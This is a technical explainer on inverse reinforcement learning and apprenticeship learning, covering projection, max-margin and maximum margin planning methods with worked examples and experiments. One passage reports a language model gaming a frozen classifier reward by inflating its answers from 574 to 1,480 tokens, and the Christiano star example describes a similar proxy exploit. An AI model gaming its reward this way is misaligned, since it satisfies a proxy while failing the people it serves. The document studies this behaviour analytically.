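Suppose the robot can take only routes A, B and E, whose feature expectations for time saved and distance from pedestrians are (5, 2), (0, 6) and (4, 4). The operator demonstrates E, and the method starts from A.

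| Round | Weights (time, distance) | Margin | Best route under these weights | New m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 2) | 2.236 | B | (3.41, 3.27) |
| 2 | (0.585, 0.732) | 0.937 | E | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | none, the method stops | |

In round 1, the weights are E minus A. The best route under them is B, which scores 12, compared with 4 for E and −1 for A. The update then gives λ = 13/41, or about 0.317, and moves m to the mixture of A and B described above. In round 2, the weights point in the direction (4, 5). With w scaled to length 1, E scores 0.937 higher than both A and B. The best route is now E, so the update moves m to E, leaving no gap between them. The max-margin method would go through the same directions, because with only A and B on the list, the mixture closest to E lies on the line between them.

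The weights in round 1 would be a poor estimate of what the operator wants. They penalize saving time, and under them the operator should have taken B. If the method started from B instead, the first weights would be (4, −2), which reward the robot for going near people. Either way, round 2 gives (0.585, 0.732) and the method finds E.

If the method started from E, it would stop at once, with first weights of (0, 0) and a margin of zero. The learner would have a perfect policy but no information about the reward, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee would still hold.

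### The margin is the distance left to cover

For both methods, the margin is a distance. In the max-margin method it is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the policies on the list. To see why, let m be that nearest mixture. Because m is an average of the listed policies, the smallest gap can't exceed its own gap, w·(μ_E − m), and for a w of length 1 this is at most the distance from m to μ_E. The w that points straight from m to μ_E reaches this limit. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, derive the same equality from the minimax theorem of game theory. (The distance depends on the units of the features, and so do the weights.)

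Adding a policy to the list can only bring the nearest mixture closer, so the margin never grows. In the earlier sections the alternatives were fixed, and a large margin meant the demonstrated behavior clearly beat all of them. Here the learner keeps adding better imitations, including the demonstrated behavior itself if the learner finds that, so a large margin means the imitation is still poor.

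Late in a run, the weights can therefore depend mostly on sampling error. Suppose all three routes are on the list and the learner has estimated μ_E from a few runs, with an error of 0.1 in each feature:

- With an estimate of (3.9, 3.9), some mixture of the routes matches it exactly, so the margin is zero and there are no weights.
- With (4.1, 4.1), the weights point in the direction (1, 1).
- With (4.1, 3.9), they point in the direction (2, 1), where E ties with A.
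- With (3.9, 4.1), they point in the direction (1, 2), where E ties with B.

The last two directions are opposite edges of the consistent set. These differences don't matter for imitation, because in every case the learner has already found the right route and the remaining distance is at most 0.14, but they matter a lot to anyone who takes the final weights as the operator's priorities. An estimate outside the range of achievable feature expectations can also push λ above 1 in the projection formula, so Zahavy and colleagues cap it at 1 to keep m a mixture.

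Guarantees about the weights themselves need further assumptions, which Abbeel and Ng do not make. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that no two weight vectors lead to the same behavior. They prove that, for linear rewards, the squared error of the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also add a bonus for randomness to the objective, and the estimate approaches the demonstrator's true weights only if the demonstrator acts optimally for that modified objective.

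### How many rounds and demonstrations the methods need

Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods stop after at most a constant times

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

rounds, if every feature lies between 0 and 1. The number of states doesn't appear. The reason is geometric, and a slightly simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let D be the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. Each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so D is at most √k/(1 − γ).

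1. Let p be the feature expectations of the optimal policy for w = μ_E − m. The demonstrator's policy was also available, so w·p is at least w·μ_E. Measured from m in the direction of w, p is therefore at least as far out as μ_E, which is at distance t.
2. The line from m to p has length at most D, so the cosine of its angle with w is at least t/D. Moving m to the closest point on the line leaves a distance of t times the sine of this angle, which is at most t√(1 − t²/D²).
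3. It follows that 1/t² grows by at least 1/D² in every round. After n rounds, t is at most D/√n.

The margin is thus at most ε after D²/ε² rounds, and this number of rounds is at most k/((1 − γ)²ε²). The logarithm in Abbeel and Ng's bound comes from assuming that every round makes as little progress as the final round. The max-margin method satisfies the same bound, since the nearest mixture of all the listed policies is at least as close as the nearest point on one line.

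Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm by showing that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. This algorithm, from 1956, minimizes a smooth function over a convex set by repeatedly solving a linear problem over the set and moving part of the way toward the solution. In the projection method, the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, the set contains the feature expectations of all policies and their mixtures, and the linear problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. They also tested a variant that can reduce the weight on unhelpful policies. This variant needs on the order of log(1/ε) rounds, though with a constant that depends on the shape of the set. It converged faster than the original on a small grid and in a driving simulator.

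The max-margin method corresponds to another variant of Frank–Wolfe, which in every round recomputes the best mixture of all the policies found so far. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that this gives it a better theoretical convergence rate than the projection method, "as was observed empirically" in 2004. In the 2004 experiments, however, the projection method did slightly better.

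The learner also needs enough demonstrations to estimate μ_E. Abbeel and Ng show that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the final policy to be within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here m is the number of trajectories.) Half of ε goes to estimation error and half to the remaining margin. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its mean, keeps each feature's error below ε/(2√k). The combined error over k features is then at most ε/2.

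With 15 features, δ = 0.05 and an allowed error of 10% of the largest possible value, the formula requires about 19,000 trajectories. Later work suggests the factor of k can be avoided. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the error in a policy's value is no larger than the largest error in any single feature. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire use this bound to replace 2k with 18 when other sources of error are negligible, and they believe the same analysis applies to the projection method.

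Neither theorem requires the demonstrator to be optimal. If the features leave out part of the true reward, the loss grows in proportion to the size of that part.

### Each reward is a worst case

Abbeel and Ng describe step 2 as an attempt to guess the demonstrator's reward. Weights that penalize saving time make more sense on another reading, which Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), develop. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a policy or a mixture ψ, an opponent chooses the weights, and the learner's payoff is

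w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E,

the amount by which the learner beats the demonstrator. The opponent wants this to be as low as possible. In Abbeel and Ng's loop, w is the opponent's best choice against the policies found so far, the reward under which even the best of them falls furthest short of the demonstrator. Route A saves more time than E and keeps less distance from people, so the reward that makes A look worst is one that penalizes the first and values the second. The operator's actual priorities enter only through μ_E.

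In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the same weights a classifier. In each round, one part of the system learns to distinguish the demonstrator from every policy found so far, and the other searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the demonstrator. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) similarly describes the candidate cost functions as distinguishing the demonstrator from all other policies.

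Both readings explain why the learner has to remember its earlier policies. As Christiano notes, responding only to an opponent's last move is usually a bad way to play a game. If the learner compared E with only the latest route, it would switch from A to B under the weights (−1, 2), switch back to A under (4, −2), and alternate between the two forever.

Christiano also describes how the classifier can fail as a reward. Suppose a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner cannot. Collecting a star then identifies the human perfectly, so the weights may reward stars and ignore the score. A learner trained on them could score very few points even if it is capable of matching the human's score. Abbeel and Ng's theorems rule this out by assuming that the reinforcement learning step finds an optimal policy. Christiano suggests that the human look at the weights and,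 in this case, stop collecting stars.

A language model that keeps optimizing the reward weights from one round can learn to exploit them. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a classifier to separate demonstration answers from a model's own answers using eight features, including length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the classifier's score as the reward. In one comparison, they started with a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The demonstration answers averaged 532 tokens (word pieces). When they froze the classifier after its first fit, the model's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, and the classifier rated them as more typical of the demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. When they kept refitting the classifier to recent answers, the length stayed near 648 tokens. Another language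 model, acting as judge, preferred the model trained with the refitted classifier to the original model in 85.8% of decided comparisons, against 58.1% for the model trained with the frozen classifier. The two methods did about equally well when length was removed from the features, so the damage came mainly from the model exploiting that feature. Wiliński and colleagues also note that the classifier's signal weakens as the model approaches the demonstrations, much as the margin does in Abbeel and Ng's loop.

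### Doing better than the demonstrator

Matching a demonstrator's feature expectations also means matching their mistakes. Syed and Schapire point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is two-sided, so the learner does neither much worse nor much better than the demonstrator.

Suppose the robot can also take the fourth route from earlier, with feature expectations (5, 5), which is better than E on both features. Starting from A, the projection method finds B and then the (5, 5) route. It then mixes all three to get back down to E, taking A on 41% of runs, B on 19% and the (5, 5) route on 40%. A designer who examined the list of routes could still pick the better one, so Christiano's remark that the framework will never outperform the demonstrator applies to the mixture but not to every route on the list.

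Syed and Schapire avoid the problem by restricting the opponent. They assume that the designer knows which features are good, so every weight is at least zero, and that the weights add up to 1. With these weights, the (5, 5) route beats E by exactly 1 under every reward the opponent can choose, and it is the learner's best strategy. In general, they guarantee that the learner's value is at least the demonstrator's plus v* minus ε, where v* is the value of the game and is never negative.

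Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight toward the features on which this policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. At the end it returns an equal mixture of all the policies. The bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's analysis. But it contains a constant of about 40, so it is smaller than the k/((1 − γ)²ε²) derived above only when there are more than about 220 features.

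They compared their algorithm with the projection method in a driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | Measure | Demonstrator's result | Projection method | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Speed | fast | fast | fast |
| | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Speed | slow | slow | medium |
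| | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
| | Off-roads per second | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

Syed and Schapire say their policies are significantly better than the demonstrators'. For the slow driver, this is true only by the designer's standards. That driver wanted to hit cars, and rewarding this would require a negative weight on avoiding collisions, which the method excludes. With no demonstrations, the algorithm also drove at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road, so the slow driver's demonstrations seem to have contributed little.

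The extra performance therefore comes from the assumed signs of the features. If the operator avoids the (5, 5) route because it crosses a flower bed, and no feature records flower beds, the projection method will send the robot across the flower bed on 40% of runs, and Syed and Schapire's method will do so on every run. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when the designer is unsure of the feature's sign. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the method goes back to imitation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this game as its starting point for learning from imperfect demonstrators.

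### The grid experiment

Abbeel and Ng first tested their methods on grids of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. Every region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward of random size, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy. When the learner knew μ_E exactly, the max-margin and projection methods approached it at similar speeds over 30 rounds.

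They then varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000 and compared their approach with three simpler ones. One copied the demonstrator's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and acted randomly elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, based on how often the demonstrator had chosen each action there. Abbeel and Ng's learner approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the others needed. Specifying which regions had rewards, without their sizes, further reduced the number of trajectories it needed.

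Part of this advantage comes from information that the simpler methods did not use. Abbeel and Ng's learner was given the transition probabilities and could compute an optimal policy for any reward, so it could find a route to a region from cells the demonstrator never visited. Swamy and colleagues show more generally that a learner's shortfall grows at worst in proportion to the length of the task if it can run its own policy in the environment, but can grow with the square of the length if it only compares actions in recorded states.

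The measure of success was also generous, because it counted only the returned policy that did best under the true reward. A real learner would need a person to find that policy or would have to settle for a mixture of policies. The true weights were available in this grid experiment, but Abbeel and Ng report only distances and performance, so their results provide no evidence of how accurate the learned weights were.

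### What the driving weights mean

In the driving experiment, the learner's car travels at 56 mph on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer to any lane or drive off the road on either side. Five features record its position, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where zero means a collision. One of the authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds for each style and chose a policy by inspection.

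Abbeel and Ng report that the learner qualitatively reproduced every style, and the feature expectations mostly agree. In the "nice" style, which avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, the driver and the learner each spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The match was looser in the "nasty" style, where the goal was to hit as many cars as possible. The driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%, though the learner hit cars slightly more often.

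Abbeel and Ng also list the weights that produced each chosen policy. They say that their theory guarantees nothing about these weights, but that the values generally make intuitive sense. The table shows the weights for the nice style and for the style of driving in the middle lane and ignoring other cars.

| Feature | Nice: driver's share of time | Nice: weight | Middle lane: driver's share of time | Middle lane: weight |
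|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0% | −0.0767 | 6% | 0.0094 |
| Off-road left | 0% | −0.0439 | 0% | −0.0108 |
| Left lane | 13% | 0.0077 | 0% | −0.2765 |
| Middle lane | 20% | 0.0078 | 100% | 0.8126 |
| Right lane | 60% | 0.0318 | 0% | −0.5099 |
| Off-road right | 7% | −0.0035 | 0% | −0.0154 |

The stated order of preference for the nice style was right lane, middle lane, left lane, then off-road. The weights follow this order, and collisions have the most negative weight, but the middle and left lanes are practically tied, with weights only 0.0001 apart. The weights also penalize driving off the left side of the road about twelve times as heavily as driving off the right. The stated preference doesn't include this distinction, but the driver made it in practice, leaving the road on the right 7% of the time and never on the left.

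A verbal ranking can't confirm the sizes of the weights, and some of them look wrong. The highest priority was supposed to be avoiding collisions. Yet colliding in the right lane scores 0.0318 − 0.0767 = −0.0449 per step, almost the same as driving off the road on the left, at −0.0439. (The other nine distance features, whose weights Abbeel and Ng don't list, could change this comparison.)

The signs of the position weights are weaker evidence of what the driver likes than they seem. In all five styles, the five position weights add up to zero, apart from rounding, because both methods make the weights proportional to μ_E minus the feature expectations of a mixture of earlier policies. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the shares of time have the same total in both terms, and the totals cancel in the subtraction. Some positions must therefore get negative weights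 even if the driver likes all five. Adding the same number to all five weights would not change how the policies rank, so only the differences between the weights matter.

In the middle-lane style, the driver never used the other four positions, and the description doesn't rank them, yet their weights range from −0.0108 to −0.5099. The right lane gets almost twice the penalty of the left because the earlier policies in the mixture had spent almost twice as much time there. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a planner using these weights would drive off the road rather than use either remaining lane, although nothing in the two minutes of driving supports that choice.

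## Maximum margin planning: a larger margin for worse alternatives

Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method requires the demonstrator to beat only the policies found so far, all by the same margin. Ratliff and colleagues compare the demonstration with every possible policy at once and require a larger margin over worse policies.

They developed maximum margin planning for outdoor robots. The robot's perception system computes features of each patch of ground, and its planner finds the path with the lowest total cost, where cost is negative reward. Engineers usually tuned these costs by hand until the robot behaved well. With their method, a person instead draws good paths on a few maps, and the learner looks for weights that make the planner choose those paths. The planner can then use the same weights on new maps with new goals.

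### Why the margin cannot be fixed

Comparing E with every possible policy includes the near copies of E that the earlier list of alternatives had to leave out. Consider a mixture that takes route A with probability ε and otherwise follows E. E's gap over this mixture is only ε times its gap over A, which is w·d, where d is the difference vector against A. Requiring a gap of 1 over the mixture therefore means w·d ≥ 1/ε, which no weights can satisfy for every ε.

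Ratliff and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the fixed margin with a loss L, a number set by the designer that says how bad it is to follow an alternative instead of the demonstration. Each gap must be at least as large as that alternative's loss:

w·d ≥ L for every alternative.

The loss must be linear in the number of visits to each state–action pair. The designer gives each pair a number that is zero along the demonstration and zero or more elsewhere, and a policy's loss is the average total it collects. The mixture of E and A then has a loss of ε times A's loss. Its requirement is εw·d ≥ εL, and the ε cancels, so the mixture adds no condition beyond A's own. The demonstration can also stay on the list, because its gap and its loss are both zero.

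On a grid where paths never loop, there are finitely many paths, and a fixed margin is possible in principle. But it would require the same minimum gap for a path that strays by one cell as for a path through a lake. In *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich compared a fixed margin with a loss-based one on a different task, reading words, where each output is a sequence of letters. With 600 training examples and 5,500 test examples, the model trained with the loss-based margin made noticeably fewer errors than the one trained with a fixed margin of 1, which did somewhat better than the one trained with no margin.

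### The quadratic program and slack

With n demonstrations, the program in its simplest form is:

minimize ½‖w‖² + (γ/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w·d ≥ L − ζᵢ for every alternative to demonstration i.

The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which demonstration i may fall short of its requirements, and γ sets the penalty for falling short. Keeping w short serves the same purpose as the earlier limit on its length.

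There are too many policies to list, but the learner only needs the alternative with the largest shortfall, L − w·d. Rewards and losses both add up along a path, so the learner can find this alternative by solving an ordinary planning problem with each step's loss added to its reward. Ratliff and colleagues use this in two ways.

One way to avoid a separate constraint for every policy is to add a variable for the value of each state. For every action, this value must be at least the action's reward plus its loss plus the average value of the next state. Values that satisfy these constraints are at least as high as the total reward plus loss of any policy. So if the demonstration's reward plus its slack is at least the value of the starting state, the demonstration meets its margin requirement against every policy. The number of constraints then grows with the number of state–action pairs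 instead of the number of policies, but the program is often still too large to solve on maps where A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, is fast.

The other way removes the slack variables. At the solution, each slack equals the largest shortfall, so the learner can minimize

(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ max over alternatives of (L − w·d),

where λ takes the place of 1/γ. This is the hinge form, and it has no local minima to get stuck in. The shortfall also limits how badly the planner can do on a training map. If the planner prefers some path to the demonstration, that path's gap is zero or negative, so its shortfall is at least its loss.

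### Training with the loss added

Ratliff and colleagues minimize the hinge form with the subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks. The kinks here are at weights where two alternatives tie for the largest shortfall. The algorithm is:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. For each demonstration, add the loss to the reward of every state–action pair and run the planner.
3. Compute the difference vector d between the demonstration and the planner's path.
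4. Replace w with w + α(average d − λw), where α is the step size.
5. If the planner needs positive costs, as A* does, adjust w to keep them positive.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer sets a loss of 1 for route A and 2 for route B, with α and λ both equal to 0.1. The table shows the first four rounds.

| Round | Weights (time, distance) | Score of E | Score of A plus 1 | Score of B plus 2 | Planner's choice |
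|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 2 | (0.40, −0.20) | 0.80 | 2.60 | 0.80 | A |
| 3 | (0.30, 0.00) | 1.19 | 2.48 | 2.01 | A |
| 4 | (0.19, 0.20) | 1.58 | 2.37 | 3.21 | B |

After about 20 rounds the weights hover around (1, 1). At exactly (1, 1), the routes E, A and B score 8, 7 and 6, and adding the losses brings all three to 8.

The added loss acts as a bonus for leaving the demonstration, so bad states get higher scores during training than they will later. If the demonstration is still a best path with the bonuses included, it beats each alternative by at least that alternative's loss once they are removed. In Ratliff and colleagues' experiments, the paths planned with the loss added were generally worse than the final ones, as expected.

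With a constant step size, the weights quickly approach the minimum but may keep moving around it. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number, they converge to the minimum, but more slowly.

The same update also works when planning problems arrive one at a time and the learner sees the correct path only after choosing its own. Suppose some weights w* meet every requirement without slack, and the features of each state form a vector of length at most 1. Ratliff and colleagues show that the total loss over n problems is at most

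(1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w*‖².

Setting λ = √(1 + ln n)/(‖w*‖√n) makes the two terms equal, with a sum of 2‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The published bound omits the factor of 2. The bound on the total loss grows like √(n ln n), so the average loss per problem goes to zero. If ‖w*‖ is 1, the bound on the average is 0.47 after 100 problems and 0.064 after 10,000. If only a small margin is achievable, w* is longer and the guarantee is weaker. When no weights are perfect, the later analysis in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* adds the total shortfall of w* to the bound, so the average loss need not go to zero.

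### The same demonstration with different losses

For the delivery robot, we can solve the program without slack by hand. Both comparisons are tight whatever the losses are, so

−w₁ + 2w₂ = L_A and 4w₁ − 2w₂ = L_B.

Adding the equations gives w₁ = (L_A + L_B)/3, and substituting this into the first gives w₂ = (4L_A + L_B)/6.

| Loss of A | Loss of B | Weights (time, distance) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
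| 1 | 1 | (0.67, 0.83) | (4, 5) |
| 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 4 | (1.67, 1.33) | (5, 4) |

In every row, the operator demonstrated route E over the same two alternatives, and only the losses changed. That change makes distance from pedestrians worth more than time in the first row and less in the last, which reverses the choice between the fast and cautious routes on the second square.

The designer can choose the losses to get any direction strictly inside the wedge of weights consistent with the demonstration. The ratio w₂/w₁ is (4L_A + L_B)/(2(L_A + L_B)), which falls from 2 toward ½ as B's loss grows relative to A's. Because the loss determines where in the wedge the answer lies, it acts as a prior on the reward, an assumption the designer makes before seeing any data.

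Suppose the loss counts the grid cells that a route does not share with E. Route B goes a long way around the square, so it has a large loss and the program must give it a much lower reward than E. Since B is the slow route, this requires a higher weight on time. The learned value of time then depends partly on the layout of the square, which the designer may not intend.

Ratliff and colleagues also list more direct ways to include prior knowledge. The designer can penalize the distance of w from a prior guess instead of from zero, or require one kind of terrain to have at least twice the cost of another. These assumptions about the reward are explicit, so they are easier to check than assumptions that enter through the loss.

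### What common losses assume

The simplest loss for path planning counts the states that the planner visits and the demonstrator did not, and treats every departure as equally bad. A path one cell to the left of the demonstrated one gets nearly the maximum loss, so the learner tries to give it a much lower reward even if the ground is practically the same.

Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a smoothed version, which gives nearby paths a small loss. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009), which extends the method to nonlinear costs, usually uses a loss that rises gradually from 0 on the demonstrated path to 1 far from it. This makes sense if the person drawing the path was slightly careless. But it assumes that places close together on the map are about equally good, which is wrong at the edge of a river. A path one cell to the side could run through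 the water, and the smoothed loss would require the demonstrated path to beat it by hardly any margin.

A designer can also mark state–action pairs as poor by giving them a high loss. The learner then tries to make paths that include those pairs score far below the demonstration. This assumes the designer already knows part of the answer. It also depends on the features distinguishing the marked pairs from better ones, because the final reward doesn't include the loss. If a marked swamp has the same features as the meadow that the demonstrator crossed, no weights can give a swamp cell a lower reward than a meadow cell.

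For tasks other than route planning, *Learning to Search* bases the loss on physical distance. The loss for a robot's footstep is the squared distance from the demonstrated footstep, up to a constant. The loss for a grasp compares the positions of the three fingertips with those in the demonstrated grasp, matched in whichever order fits best, so a grasp that differs only in which finger goes where has zero loss. These choices assume that physically similar actions are about equally good.

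### Satellite images and laser maps

Ratliff and colleagues first tested whether different demonstrations on the same kind of map lead to different behavior. The features came from one satellite image, which they divided into five color classes, with smoothed copies to show what was nearby. They trained one planner on a single path that followed a road, and another on a single path that kept to the trees, as if to stay hidden. On a separate part of the image, the first planner followed roads and the second stayed under cover. With one path per behavior and no numerical results, this is only an illustration. But both runs used the same features, so the difference in behavior must have come from the paths and the losses built around them.

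The second test used laser scans from a helicopter. The features included the mean and variation of elevation, reflectance and color. Outside the training area, the learned paths often matched the demonstrated ones. Where they differed, the learned paths still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Ratliff and colleagues compared these paths with two baselines:

- **A classifier that predicts the next step.** It received the same local features plus the distance and direction to the goal. It typically predicted 70–85% of individual steps correctly, but its paths were poor. Even at 85%, if errors were independent, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row would be about 4%.
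- **Costs learned from hand-labeled regions.** A trainer marked areas as low, medium or high cost, after seeing the cost maps that maximum margin planning had produced. The resulting map looked right, but the planner's paths were significantly worse.

The second baseline is more informative because it used the same kind of planner and a person gave it more explicit information about costs. A cost map can look sensible and still get the trade-offs between two paths wrong. However, the comparison measured the same loss that maximum margin planning reduces in training, though on held-out paths.

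### Boosted features and nonlinear costs

A weighted sum of features works only if someone has chosen good features. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues show this in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, where they gave the linear method a grayscale overhead image, five blurred copies of it and a constant as features. The best cost map it could find was almost uniform, so the planner took nearly straight lines to the goal.

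MMPBoost extends maximum margin planning by learning new features during training. It runs the planner with the loss added, then collects the features of the cells on the planner's path and on the demonstrated path. It trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart, uses the classifier's output for every cell as a new feature, and refits the weights. On the grayscale image, the first new feature was largely a road detector, and the resulting planner did much better than the linear one. It also outperformed the linear method with features designed by hand for this imagery.

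In another test, Ratliff and colleagues used 301 examples from several kilometers of driving by an experienced operator, each covering the next 10 meters of the robot's path. After a few rounds, MMPBoost had a clearly lower average loss than a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. MMPBoost started from the engineers' feature maps, and the comparison seems to cover the same examples it trained on, so part of the advantage may not carry over to new terrain.

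The demonstrator can also be another program. Ratliff and colleagues trained a fast two-dimensional planner to imitate the body paths that a slow footstep planner produced for a two-legged robot, then used the fast planner to guide the slow one's search. In a typical setting, the search examined about a tenth as many possibilities as it did when guided by straight-line distance, though the plans it found scored somewhat worse.

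According to *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, MMPBoost's classifiers use only two paths at a time, so they can miss the effect of a new feature on the rest of the map.

The 2009 extension, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), trains a function in a similar way but uses it as the logarithm of the cost. In the simplest version, the cost of a cell is e^(w·φ). This is always positive, as A* requires, and it allows a much wider range of costs, since adding 5 to w·φ multiplies the cost by about 148. On another set of blurred grayscale images, the linear method again produced roughly shortest paths, while the exponential version reproduced the demonstrator's behavior on new ground after six rounds. In the original method, a feature measured on a scale ten times larger can dominate the result. LEARCH avoids this by using a least-squares fit to update the weights.

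With the exponential, the total cost of a path is no longer w·μ, as it was in the earlier sections. Doubling w can therefore change which path is best, and the weights that fit a demonstration need not form a cone.

### When no weights explain the demonstrations

The main objection to maximum margin planning is that often no single weight vector makes every demonstration optimal, let alone better than each alternative by a margin equal to that alternative's loss. This is because people take routes that are slightly too long and care about things the features leave out.

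Maximum margin planning adds slack to its constraints, so the program always has a solution and the demonstrations need not be optimal under the learned reward. This suits the method's purpose, which is to agree with the demonstrated path as measured by the loss. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains that the method does not assume the demonstrator is optimal or even has a reward.

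However, a program with slack can fail to explain a demonstration that some weights would have explained. In the delivery robot example, with losses of 1 for A and 2 for B, the solution has no slack and weights (1, 1) as long as λ is at most 2/3. For larger λ, the solution has shorter weights but some shortfall. When λ is above about 2.8, the shortfall is so large that the weights are outside the consistent set. With λ = 4, they are about (0.27, 0.09), and route A has a reward 0.10 higher than route E. The designer therefore has to choose λ carefully, for example by testing on held-out demonstrations.

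When the demonstration really is inconsistent, slack can produce strange compromises. Suppose the square also has the (5, 5) route from earlier, and the designer gives it a loss of 1. The smallest possible slack is then 1.2, and only the weights (0.2, 0) reach it. The operator's choice of E over A was evidence that distance from pedestrians matters, but under these weights distance has no effect, and A scores the same as the (5, 5) route. If all three alternatives had a loss of 1, the solution would be zero weights. These compromises arise because the slack depends only on the largest shortfall, and the program can reduce the shortfall against the (5, 5) route only by narrowing the gap over the other alternatives.

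One bad demonstration can also interfere with what the learner gets from good ones. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell call a path unachievable if no cost function available to the learner makes it optimal. Suppose someone crosses a uniform field of grass in 110 cells when 100 would do. In every round, the learner raises the cost of grass once for each of the 100 cells on the planner's path and lowers it once for each of the 110 on the demonstrated path, so the net effect is to lower it. No positive cost can give the longer path a lower total cost, so the updates keep pushing the cost of grass toward zero, which works against other demonstrations that avoid grass.

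Ratliff and colleagues report that many real demonstrations are poor enough to harm generalization, even with slack. They propose two remedies:

- **Normalizing the paths.** The learner scales each path's visit counts to the same total size before comparing them. In the uniform field, the two effects then cancel and the cost of grass stays where it is.
- **Allowing a corridor.** The learner replaces the demonstrated path with the cheapest path inside a corridor around it, so small wobbles in the drawing no longer matter. The objective can then have local minima, although Ratliff and colleagues found that these were satisfactory when they had more than a few demonstrations.

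Both remedies reduced the loss on held-out paths, as long as the corridor wasn't too wide. Ratliff and colleagues used them to make cost maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. On satellite images of about 60 square kilometers, the average loss on held-out paths was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with an engineered one. At two test sites, they also drove the vehicle over the same course with each map.

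| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Course 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Course 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Course 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Course 2, no prior map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly farther but faster, and its total cost was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other. This is stronger evidence than the earlier path comparisons because the costs in the table come from the vehicle's own sensors and an engineered scoring system, not from the loss used in training. However, the test covered only two courses and used LEARCH with both remedies, not the original linear method.

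### The Google Maps comparison

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reported much larger tests, comparing several methods on real trips in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando, with 360,000 trips for validation. A prediction counted as correct only if the highest-reward route matched the traveler's route exactly. The table compares maximum margin planning, trained by gradient steps as in LEARCH, with maximum-entropy methods, which assume that travelers are more likely to take better routes but not certain to take the best one.

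| Reward model | Driving: max margin | Driving: max entropy | Two-wheelers: max margin | Two-wheelers: max entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 42.4% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Separate reward for each edge of the road graph | 48.5% | 49.2% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 45.4% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Neural network plus edge rewards | 46.8% | 50.1% | 52.2% | 54.9% |

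Maximum entropy was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to just over 3 percentage points. For driving, maximum margin planning with a weighted sum did slightly worse than the hand-tuned costs it started from, which scored 42.7%. For two-wheelers, it improved on the hand-tuned 44.8%. The reward model sometimes mattered more than the method. Maximum margin planning with a separate reward for each edge beat maximum entropy with a weighted sum.

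The scoring tested the single best route, which maximum margin planning trains the planner to get right, so it did not favor maximum entropy. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* attributes the method's weakness to a lack of robustness to "real-world noise", which fits the objection about imperfect demonstrations. Thousands of travelers with different habits and knowledge of the roads are unlikely to share one set of weights. But the experiment did not isolate noise as the cause, and it included only three margin settings, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so a better loss might have narrowed the difference.

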